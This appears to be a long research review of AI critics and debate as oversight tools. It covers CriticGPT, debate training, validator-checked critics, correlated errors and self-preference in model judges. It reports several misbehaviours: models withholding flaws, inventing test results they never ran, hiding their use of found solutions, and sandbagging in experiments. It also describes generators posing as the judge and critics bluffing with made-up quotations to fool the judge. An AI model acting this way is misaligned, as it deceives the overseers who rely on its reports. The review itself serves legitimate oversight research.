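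The remaining explanation is that the model withholds the flaw to serve some goal. There is little reason to suspect this of a 2022 model that learned to imitate people's comments on summaries, but this explanation would be harder to dismiss if a current model showed the same gap.

Changing the critic's situation could help to tell these explanations apart:

| Explanation | If developers reward it for reporting every flaw | Other evidence |
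|---|---|---|
| It can't explain the flaw | It adds guesses but few real flaws | It still rates the work as flawed after someone repairs the flaw |
| Training didn't reward reporting | It reports more real flaws | It reports the same flaws whoever wrote the work and whatever the verdict is for |
| It withholds the flaw on purpose | It may report more only when it expects a check | It reports a flaw in one setting and omits the same flaw in another where reporting would harm its aim |

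These tests aren't conclusive. A critic might report less about some authors' work because it learned during training to be polite to them. And a critic that withholds a flaw on purpose could also give the work a low probability of being flawed. It would then look as bad at detecting flaws as at reporting them, and the gap would disappear. A small gap is therefore not evidence that a critic is honest, so other tests for withheld flaws retrain the model or examine its internal activity.

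### CriticGPT's trade-off

How many flaws a critic reports also depends on how its developers balance finding real flaws against avoiding invented ones. McAleese and colleagues studied this tradeoff in 2024 with CriticGPT, the GPT-4-based critic that caught more planted bugs than human contractors did.

The contractors who planted bugs in the code were asked to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, so that the bugs wouldn't be too easy to find. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. A reward model was trained to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT was trained with reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

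*OpenAI's Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people reviewing code with CriticGPT's help outperformed people without it 60% of the time. It also found problems in ChatGPT training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. When it reported a problem in one of these answers, contractors agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second reviewer rated such answers similarly poorly only 6% of the time. (The two figures aren't directly comparable, since the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had singled out.)

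Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include invented or trivial ones. Models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones. Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT more cautious, and its critiques could be less complete than ordinary ChatGPT's on bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. McAleese and colleagues attribute this partly to the caution and partly to training CriticGPT with less computing power.

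They therefore added a search that produced 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward score + length bonus × number of passages criticised.

Suppose a short critique has a reward score of 2.0 and criticises two passages, while a longer one scores 1.4 and criticises five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per criticised passage, the short critique has the higher total, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the longer one does, 2.9 to 2.6. In practice, changing the bonus moved CriticGPT from an average of two criticised passages to five.

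CriticGPT may therefore leave out a flaw that it would have reported at a different setting, without any change in its abilities or aims. McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training other models. When people worked with the critic, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer, because they removed many of its dubious comments.

The experiment measured how many bugs CriticGPT reported, but not how many it detected. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code, but they used these models to check that the inserted bugs weren't obvious. They didn't compare the models' results with CriticGPT's reports.

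### Evidence from current models

Nobody appears to have repeated Saunders and colleagues' full comparison on current models, so whether the gap has narrowed since 2022 is unknown.

Part of the reason may be that benchmarks often don't separate discriminating from critiquing. *RealCritic* (2025) points out that an earlier benchmark, CriticBench, counted a critique as good whenever its verdict was correct, so it measured only discrimination. Kong and colleagues' benchmark of proofs comes closer to separating the two, since GPT-5.5 scored lower on flawed proofs when the marking considered its reasons as well as its verdicts. But some of that difference could come from cases where the model rejected a flawed proof over an invented error without detecting the real one.

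OpenAI's code reviewer, a successor to CriticGPT, still reports more or fewer problems depending on its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues told it either to report only the most critical and certain problems or to share as many findings as possible. As with CriticGPT, it caught more real bugs but also raised more false alarms under the second instruction.

The reviewer uses the same underlying model that writes much of the code it checks. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks, but say there is "no clean direct measurement" of this. As a rough substitute, they compare its reviews of the model's code with its reviews of people's code. Authors changed the code in response to 46% of its comments on the model's work and 53% of those on people's work. The researchers consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but these percentages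 cover only the comments it made.

The researchers also tested how many known bugs the reviewer found. An earlier version of the reviewer had pointed out these bugs in its comments, and people had confirmed them. The test therefore could not include a flaw that both versions detected but did not report.

Training seems to affect how often models mention flaws in their own work. In May 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.8 was about four times less likely than its predecessor to let flaws in its own code pass without comment. It may detect more flaws, report more of those it detects, or both.

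The most direct evidence of withholding comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model. Anthropic's researchers used a tool that translates the model's internal activity at a given word into English. A second model compared these translations with the first model's writing. In one recurring pattern, the internal activity indicated that a caveat mattered, but the model left it out of its answer.

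A critic that did this would be withholding a flaw. But the transcripts weren't specifically reviews of other models' work, and most came from an early version of the model. Anthropic had also selected transcripts that its monitoring had flagged as concerning, so the finding doesn't show how common such omissions are. It also doesn't show why the model left the caveat out, which it could have done to keep the answer short. Anthropic didn't consider the pattern a sign of significant misalignment.

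The same tool suggested that the model sometimes knowingly invents evidence. In a coding session where it could not run code, the model wrote that one of two strategies had won decisively "in my runs", but according to the internal description, it had never run the test. A critic that did this could make up a test result to support a flaw that doesn't exist.

Models also leave out information they have plainly used. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 coding tasks in which the solution was somewhere in the files, and 70.1% of the time it used the solution without telling the user. It may have been hiding the source or treating it as not worth mentioning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a surprising number of cases in which that model confidently gave an answer it was unsure about.

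### Do models sandbag when reviewing?

In experiments, models have deliberately underperformed, but often after researchers told them to or gave them a reason. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a sceptical review of research on scheming by AI models, describes two examples. In one, researchers instructed a model to answer incorrectly if the correct answer might provide dangerous information. In the other, researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that they would not deploy it if it got more than half the answers right. The model did worse than it did without that warning, and it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. These results show that a model can deliberately underperform when it has a reason to, but not how often it would find such a reason while reviewing ordinary work.

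AI companies treat this possibility as a risk. Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage by its models listed widespread sandbagging on safety research as one of nine ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk of catastrophic sabotage from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. That was a judgement about sabotage in general by older models, not a measurement of how they review work.

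Anthropic reports that it found no sandbagging when monitoring its internal use of Mythos 5.1. It also checked 500 transcripts from tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grading model scored every transcript at 1 out of 10 or lower for signs of sandbagging. These checks cover tests on which a model might deliberately underperform, but not tests of Mythos 5.1 as a critic.

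They could also miss rare or well-hidden cases. If the model sandbagged in 1% of cybersecurity tests, a random sample of 300 would contain no examples about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰), even with a perfect grader. A real grader may overlook a case if the model's written reasoning doesn't mention it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was better than most earlier Claude models at controlling what appears in its reasoning when told to. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model is harder to monitor.

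In one test, Anthropic asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, and told it either that Claude had produced them or that another company's model had. Its grades were 0.1 points more lenient on a 10-point scale when it was told the transcripts were Claude's. But a grade is a single number, so the test can't show whether the model would leave flaws out of a written critique.

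## Does training critics against generators make judgements more accurate?

A critic that can explain a flaw also needs an incentive to report it. Debate provides one by rewarding the critic when the judge sides with it over the generator. Training on this reward is meant to make the judge's verdicts more accurate as well, but the critic can also win by misleading the judge.

Early tests of debate, mostly without training, had mixed results. According to Kenton and colleagues, Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate helped when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success with language models as debaters, which could read a text hidden from the judge. Some of that gain may have come from the debaters quoting the text to the judge. In an earlier paper (2024), Kenton's group got more mixed results on tasks where the judge could see everything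 the debaters could.

### Training with and without a critic

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported how training a model on debates affects the judge's verdicts. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both generator and critic. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they never updated. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The generator began slightly below that level and soon overtook it, so for most of the training a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

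The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students, and each had a known answer. In the debates, the researchers used these answers only to measure results, and the generator's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes. They compared this setup with training without a critic and with training on the true answers.

| Training | What determines the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
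|---|---|---|
| No critic | The judge, after reading the solution | 72.6% |
| With a critic | The judge, after reading the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | A comparison with the known answer | 77.3% |

Adding a critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the truth:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) ≈ 0.45.

The researchers calculated a 99.9% probability that the peak was really higher with a critic. They acknowledge that this figure is overconfident, because their calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

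### Why the judge's stability matters more

The critic's effect after accuracy peaked matters more than the two extra points. Without a critic, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, but with one, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more training steps.

The table compares peak accuracy, which the researchers could find only because they had the answers. A developer who trains a model to write research reports has no such answers to measure accuracy against. The reward rises whether the reports are improving or the model is learning to fool the judge, so the developer can't tell when to stop training.

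To measure how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). It is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts have nothing to do with the truth. TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right answers it rejects:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

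Suppose a generator gets 70 of 100 problems right, both before and after it learns to fool the judge:

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All answers accepted | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 69% | 0.69 |
| After | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 92% | 0.29 |

In the experiment, the judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one. The acceptance rate alone would make the generator seem to have improved a great deal.

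Part of this difference may come from slower training. The researchers quartered the learning rate to keep the debates stable, and only half of each batch trained the generator. At any given step, the generator had therefore had less training in both mathematics and fooling the judge. A run without a critic at the same slow pace would show how much this matters.

But the generators also learned different habits. The one trained alone began to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or critic. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all by 60%. Over the same training, the judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The generator trained with a critic didn't learn to do this, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

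One problem shows the kind of error the judge missed. During the day a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The task is to count the orders in which the secretary might type the remaining letters. The generator trained alone assumed that letter 9 was still to come and that the secretary would type it first. That leaves 2⁷ = 128 orders, one for each possible set of letters remaining from the first seven. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or might type some older letters before it arrives. Including those cases gives 704 orders. The judge accepted the generator's assumption and ruled in its favour, though a critic could have refuted the assumption in a sentence.

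### How the critics won

Some of the trained critics' objections were useful in this way, pointing out a skipped step or an unjustified claim. Others were quibbles about the wording of the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. The quibbles occasionally won a few votes but rarely a majority. Kenton and colleagues also describe critics that used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge reject a solution because of its "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

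In preliminary runs with no length limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour the longer text. The generator's accuracy collapsed. The critic has an advantage because it can tailor its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any attack.

A critic that wins too often removes the information the generator learns from. Suppose the generator writes one right and one wrong solution. If the critic wins six of eight votes against the right one and all eight against the wrong one, their rewards are 0.25 and 0. Most of the votes on the right solution are mistaken, but training still favours it. If the critic wins every vote against both, both rewards are 0 and training favours neither.

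This may explain the results of Wells and colleagues (2026), who ran a similar experiment at about the same time. According to Kenton and colleagues, the generator in that experiment became more accurate even as the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious critiques. Verdicts can get worse while right solutions are still judged more favourably than wrong ones. Kenton and colleagues also point out that the problems were easier for Wells and colleagues' model, which could already solve and judge most of them before training. Wells and colleagues held it back by limiting how long it could reason. A critic with few real errors to find has more to gain from inventing them, though nobody has tested whether this caused the difference in results.

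Kenton and colleagues solved the length problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. Training dynamics and peak accuracy were similar at all three limits. At 150 words the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the generator's accuracy held up. The researchers think critics will fool the judge unless developers restrict them.

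A critic limited to 100 words may have to leave out a subtle error, even if it has detected the error and would gain by reporting it. A dozen words are enough to say that step 9 of the circle proof assumes a shortest curve exists, but a subtle error in a long argument may take a page to explain.

### Weaker judges and misleading instructions

Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and keeping its written response below fifty words. This left it little chance of solving the problems itself, so it had to rely on the debaters' arguments. Its verdicts were least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when the generator could also answer the critique. With this rebuttal, the generator became nearly as accurate as it had with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. Rebuttals did not help the stronger judge in preliminary runs, because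 its verdicts were already reliable.

The debates were less impressive than the scores. With the weakened judge, critics mostly bluffed by making up quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the generator had misread the question. The generator responded with capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, a judge that read both sides paid more attention to the mathematics than one that read only the solution and the critique.

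As an earlier section described, a generator told to give wrong answers learned to ignore the instruction. Its peak accuracy was about the same as with ordinary instructions. This also happened without a critic, so the recovery was mostly due to the judge, which usually recognised right answers. The critic helped by keeping the judge reliable afterwards.

A generator can improve while debating a dishonest critic. With the weakened judge and misleading instructions for both sides, the generator's peak accuracy was again about the same as in ordinary debates, even though the critic kept inventing errors and the judge's verdicts were worse.

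### Recognising an error and persuading the judge

A critic might bluff because it can't tell which solutions are wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues kept the generator fixed and trained two critics using the true answers. They rewarded one for correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, which it learned to do reasonably well. They rewarded the other for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, whether by attacking a solution or defending it, and it improved only slowly.

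The model could therefore learn to recognise wrong solutions but had trouble turning that ability into verdicts. Saunders and colleagues found a similar gap between judging work and explaining its flaws, but here the problem may have been the judge. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or that it changed its first assessment too rarely.

If a judge ignores a critic's explanation of a real flaw but responds to a confident bluff, training rewards bluffing, even when the critic can find the flaw.

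### What an untrained critic can do

Even without training, critics can help a judge under certain conditions. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested five pairs of models on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model was both generator and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The critic could agree or disagree with the answer. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with those it gave when the generator argued for its answer without a critic. The score was out of 100 and gave equal weight to right and wrong answers. They also reviewed the judge's correct verdicts to see how often it had worked through the problem itself.

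| Stronger model and judge | Task | Points gained with a critic | Judge checked for itself, no critic | Judge checked for itself, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
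| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critique as a claim to check. There, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of checking it. Because these two differences occurred in the same pairs, the experiment can't show which matters more. The gain also depended on the judge's prompt. With simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-122B pair gained 7.3 points instead of 14.0.

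Whether a pair gained depended on whether the critic checked answers better than the judge could alone. Supporters of recursive oversight rely on models being better at checking answers than at producing them, but all five pairs had that advantage and two still gained nothing.

Rebuttals made no measurable difference in these tests, though they helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge. This is likely because Elasky and colleagues' untrained critics mostly erred by endorsing wrong answers and seldom made up objections. Rebuttals are more useful against critics that have learned to make up convincing objections.

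Researchers at Arcadia Alignment asked in 2026 whether optimising the critic adds anything to simply having one. Training many versions would have been expensive, so they imitated it by selecting among samples. For each question they generated 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and up to 20 rebuttals to each critique, about 52,500 pieces of text in all. If J(a, c) is the judge's confidence in solution a after reading critique c, a fully optimised generator would choose the solution that achieves

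maxₐ min꜀ J(a, c),

that is, the one that holds up best against its most damaging critique. The researchers could vary how hard each side optimised by choosing the best of a few samples or of many.

On programming problems, choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy when there was no critic and raised it when there was one. But choosing the most damaging critiques instead of random ones made no measurable difference to accuracy on code, logic puzzles or Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal round improved accuracy on code and puzzles but lowered it on Lean proofs.

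Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, consider it essential to train the critic along with the generator, because in their preliminary runs fixed critics did no better than having no critic and sometimes worse. Selecting among a generator's answers picks the best of those it already gives to one question, but training the generator can make a rare trick common and spread it to every question. A fixed critic may therefore be adequate until the generator learns how to get past it. When they trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did, perhaps because one weakness in a judge can be exploited on almost any problem.

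Arcadia Alignment also used only 28 questions in its main tests, which is too few to detect a small benefit, and its debaters could not reason privately. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one, by which time the judge was already suspicious.

### When a validator settles each claim

If critics win by fooling the judge, developers can replace the judge with something harder to fool. In *RLAC*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained generators to write short biographies and computer programs. For each piece of work, the critic names one thing likely to be wrong, such as a date or an input that the program can't handle. An outside validator then checks the fact against Wikipedia or runs the program on that input. The critic gets 1 if the error is real and 0 if it isn't, and the generator gets the opposite.

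This is the same kind of contest that Arcadia Alignment studied, except that the validator's result replaces the judge's opinion, so a critic gains nothing from an unfounded claim, however confident it sounds.

Wu and colleagues also tested what happens with a critic that stays fixed and with a validator that returns random results. The table gives the average number of facts in eight-sentence biographies by a small model, Qwen3-4B:

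| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Random validator | 19.8 | 12.8 | 60.7% |
| Fixed critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic trained alongside the generator | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The fixed critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts, but only because the generator wrote fewer facts. With the trained critic, the generator wrote more correct facts and fewer incorrect ones. Training with a random validator brought no improvement, so the gains depended on the critic's claims being checked properly.

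In programming, the generator learned to evade the fixed critic. The share of that critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The effect on the finished programs was modest. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks, the model passed 91.5% before training, 92.1% with the fixed critic and 93.3% with the trained one.

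Using the critic also meant far fewer checks. For the small model's eight-sentence biographies, the method needed 48,000, compared with about 342,000 for a method that verified every fact, and it produced a higher share of correct facts (81.7% against 77.5%). But it needs fewer checks because the validator checks only what the critic flags, which leaves most facts unchecked. If the critic never flagged a certain kind of error, the generator could keep making it.

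### People as judges

Most of these experiments use a language model as judge because people are too slow for large training runs, but people may respond to debates differently. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people to choose between two statements about unfamiliar science and technology, before and after reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single model arguing for one side, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

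Results were mixed when language models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that the more capable models already knew many of the answers and had little to learn from a debate. The human result is encouraging, but people still got more than two in five questions wrong after hearing both sides, and guessing would have given 50% accuracy.

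Style can also sway people. In Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues' *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 369 people read debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be wordier, use more jargon, include logical fallacies or frame the case early. The evidence stayed the same, but the rewriting moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether that side was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The researchers kept only rewrites that swayed at least one AI judge, so typical attempts at persuasion may work less well. But training selects arguments in a similar way, because it reinforces those that win debates.

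### Tasks without ground truth

Developers most need critics for work without an answer key, such as research, but the training results come from tasks that have one. Even in mathematics, Kenton and colleagues' judge ruled only on the final answer. Under that rule, the circle proof would count as correct because the circle is the shortest curve, and the judge should rule against a critic that exposed the gap in step 9. The rule also makes the judge's job harder in one respect, because a judge that finds a mistake in the reasoning still has to work out whether the answer is right.

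One defence against a persuasive generator is to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the generator's, though this requires questions with definite answers. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small model on grade-school mathematics using its own verdicts, without a critic, and limited its reasoning so that it made many mistakes. The share of answers it approved rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When the judge had to commit to its own answer first, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers, compared with 71.9% when it was told to recompute the solution.

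A judge that follows this rule accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself. On problems it can't solve, it will usually reject right answers as well. The rule also works only when it's clear whether two answers match. Two sound research plans may have little in common, so a judge can't reject a plan just because it differs from its own.

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes training a critic on a judge's assessment of whether the critique targets a real weakness, whether the generator acts on it, and whether the work improves in that respect. This rewards the critic for more than winning an argument. But a judge that can't recognise a real weakness also can't reliably recognise an improvement, so the critic and generator could both learn to produce revisions that only look better.

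Kenton and colleagues propose to study such tasks by training small models and using a more powerful judge, which isn't used in the training, as a stand-in for the truth. Researchers could then see when the weaker judge starts to accept work that the stronger one rejects, but they would still miss flaws that both judges miss. For the most capable models, there may be no stronger judge to use.

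## Do models from one family share mistakes and favour their own work?

A critic may approve bad work even if it has no motive to do so, because it misses the same mistakes as the generator or is lenient towards work like its own. Researchers have measured both effects, but mostly in models that give a verdict or a score rather than in critics that describe flaws.

### Measuring shared mistakes

How often two models agree doesn't by itself show whether they share mistakes, because accurate models agree often simply by both being right. Suppose two critics each give the correct verdict on 90% of proofs and their mistakes are unrelated. Both are right on 81% of proofs and both are wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82%. If each were only 60% accurate, with mistakes still unrelated, they would agree on 52%.

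Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a score they call CAPA, or chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. For simple accept-or-reject verdicts, it comes down to

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two accuracies are a₁ and a₂, chance agreement is a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂). A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models with the same accuracies would, and 1 means that they always agree. Here are three imaginary pairs of critics, each judging 100 proofs:

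| Accuracy of each critic | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement | Chance agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 81 | 1 | 82% | 82% | 0 |
| 90% | 85 | 5 | 90% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 80% | 52% | 0.58 |

The third pair agrees least often, but its mistakes overlap the most. In the first pair, the second critic is right on nine of the ten proofs that the first critic gets wrong. In the second pair it is right on five of ten, and in the third on ten of forty.

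On multiple-choice questions, two models can be wrong in different ways. CAPA counts different wrong answers as disagreement and adjusts the agreement expected by chance to match. It also uses the probability each model gives to every option. If one model splits 51 to 49 between two answers and the other splits 49 to 51, CAPA therefore counts them as similar, even though their top choices differ.

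*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler measure, which is how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Agreement on right answers can't inflate this figure, but it doesn't show how often both models are wrong.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Kim and colleagues applied their measure to two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on the first, when both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on the second, the figures were 42% and 13%. One pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

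Models from the same company matched more often, by about 7 percentage points on the larger leaderboard and 2 on the smaller. A shared base architecture added about 8 points on the larger one. More accurate models also matched more often. On the smaller leaderboard, the regression implies that two models one standard deviation more accurate than average would match about 13 points more often than two average ones, a much bigger effect than sharing a company. On the larger leaderboard the difference was 5 points, slightly less than the effect of sharing a company.

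Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same group. The more accurate the models, the more their mistakes overlapped. So a critic from another company may become less independent as both companies' models improve.

Some of this trend could be an artefact of the tests. As models improve, a larger share of their "mistakes" will be on questions with a faulty answer key, where two good models would give the same answer. Goel and colleagues found that similarity rose only slightly on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend, but faulty keys could still explain some of it.

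Models of different kinds can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared three ordinary language models with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. For each decision model, they selected 84 wrong verdicts in which it had been especially confident and checked how the language models had judged the same items. The language models gave the same wrong verdict as one decision model, Jev, 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. For the other, Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

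Combining the two kinds of judge therefore helped little. When the decision model passed its uncertain cases to one of these language models, accuracy was at most 2.7 points higher than the best single judge's. Pooling the judges' votes gave no clear improvement.

The human labels in this experiment are open to doubt. Several people had rated 72 of the items that Jev got confidently wrong, and the raters disagreed on 62 of them. The raters may also have followed conventions that the judges' instructions left out, so some of the shared "errors" may be a shared reading of the instructions. Even so, anyone who asked a second model would not have learned that the raters judged the items differently.

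### Checking a relative's answers

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested whether similarity also makes models worse at checking each other. They used 37 models and nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to graduate-level science. One model, the solver, answers a question repeatedly until another, the verifier, accepts an answer. They estimate the benefit as

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right.

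Suppose 60 of a solver's 100 answers are right and the verifier accepts 54 of those. If it also accepts 12 of the 40 wrong answers, 82% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60%. If it accepts 24 of the wrong answers instead, the gain is only 9 points.

Gains were largest when the verifier came from a different family than the solver, smaller when it was another model from the same family, and smallest when a model checked itself. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves and others in their family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families.

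The self-checking result may have an innocent explanation. Newer reasoning models often check their work while answering, so the errors left in a finished answer are the ones those checks missed. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1% to 2% for two older families.

A model may also miss its own errors because they are harder to spot than other models' errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test of checking difficult mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse at catching errors in its own solutions than in those of two other models. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, which suggests that Gemini's errors were subtler.

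*Verification Mirage* (2026) allows for this in a study of questions about medical images. It considers only wrong answers, and adjusts for how readily each verifier accepts errors in general and how convincing each generator's errors are. Every verifier was still more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. The study hid who wrote each answer, so the most likely causes are a shared blind spot or a preference for familiar-looking reasoning.

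### How much self-preference is real?

Much of the research on leniency goes back to *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). They found that leading models preferred their own text to that of other models or people, and that this preference appeared to be causally linked to the models' ability to recognise their own writing. If so, a critic might be lenient towards a generator from its own family because it recognises the style.

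A commenter on their forum post suggested a simpler explanation. To mark an answer, a model in effect answers the question itself and compares the two answers. Two copies of a model tend to reach the same answer, so each marks the other's as correct, as a person would when marking their own exam.

Shared mistakes can look like favouritism. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company, because mistakes they shared with it were marked correct. The marking only compared answers, so preference played no part. Goel and colleagues had models judge written answers directly and saw a similar distortion. The largest Qwen2.5 model judged a small Qwen2.5 model to be right 71% of the time and a larger Llama model 67%. On multiple-choice versions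 of the questions, the small Qwen2.5 model was actually right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) therefore uses mathematics, factual questions and code, where the right answer is known. *Play Favorites* (2025) uses expert human ratings of more than 5,000 answers to adjust for quality. After that adjustment, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still gave higher scores to their own answers and to those of related models.

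Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that even this isn't enough, because a judge that got a question wrong is often unsure which answer is better and may pick its own by chance. They add a control:

1. They take a question on which the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer.
2. The judge chooses between the two, and they record the probability that it picks its own.
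3. They replace the judge's answer with another model's answer that was also worse than the reference, and repeat the choice.
4. The difference between the two probabilities is the judge's self-preference.

| Judge | Task | Picks its own worse answer | Extra preference compared with another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Exam questions | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Exam questions | 62.0% | 19.3 points |
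| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam questions | 35.5% | 0.3 points |
| GPT-4 | News summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Across 16 models, the control accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference on average, and about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. In a repeat of Panickssery and colleagues' experiment (last row of the table), GPT-4 was less likely to pick its own inferior summary than another model's.

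Some self-preference remained, mostly in larger models and most clearly on exam questions and open-ended tasks such as translation. Roytburg and colleagues got consistent, though noisier, results when they used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so agreement on the answer doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference. Asking the judge to reason step by step didn't reliably reduce it. Most of these models were from 2024, and nobody has established how large the effect is in current ones.

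### When a model rates what it has just written

A stronger form of leniency depends on where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same work in different formats:

- In a new conversation, the user's message contains the work and asks for a rating.
- In the "previous turn" format, the work appears as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
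- In the "same turn" format, the model writes the work and rates it in a single reply.

The work included fixes for real software bugs, code with security holes, and actions such as forwarding confidential documents. The models generally rated it as more correct and less harmful when it appeared as their own.

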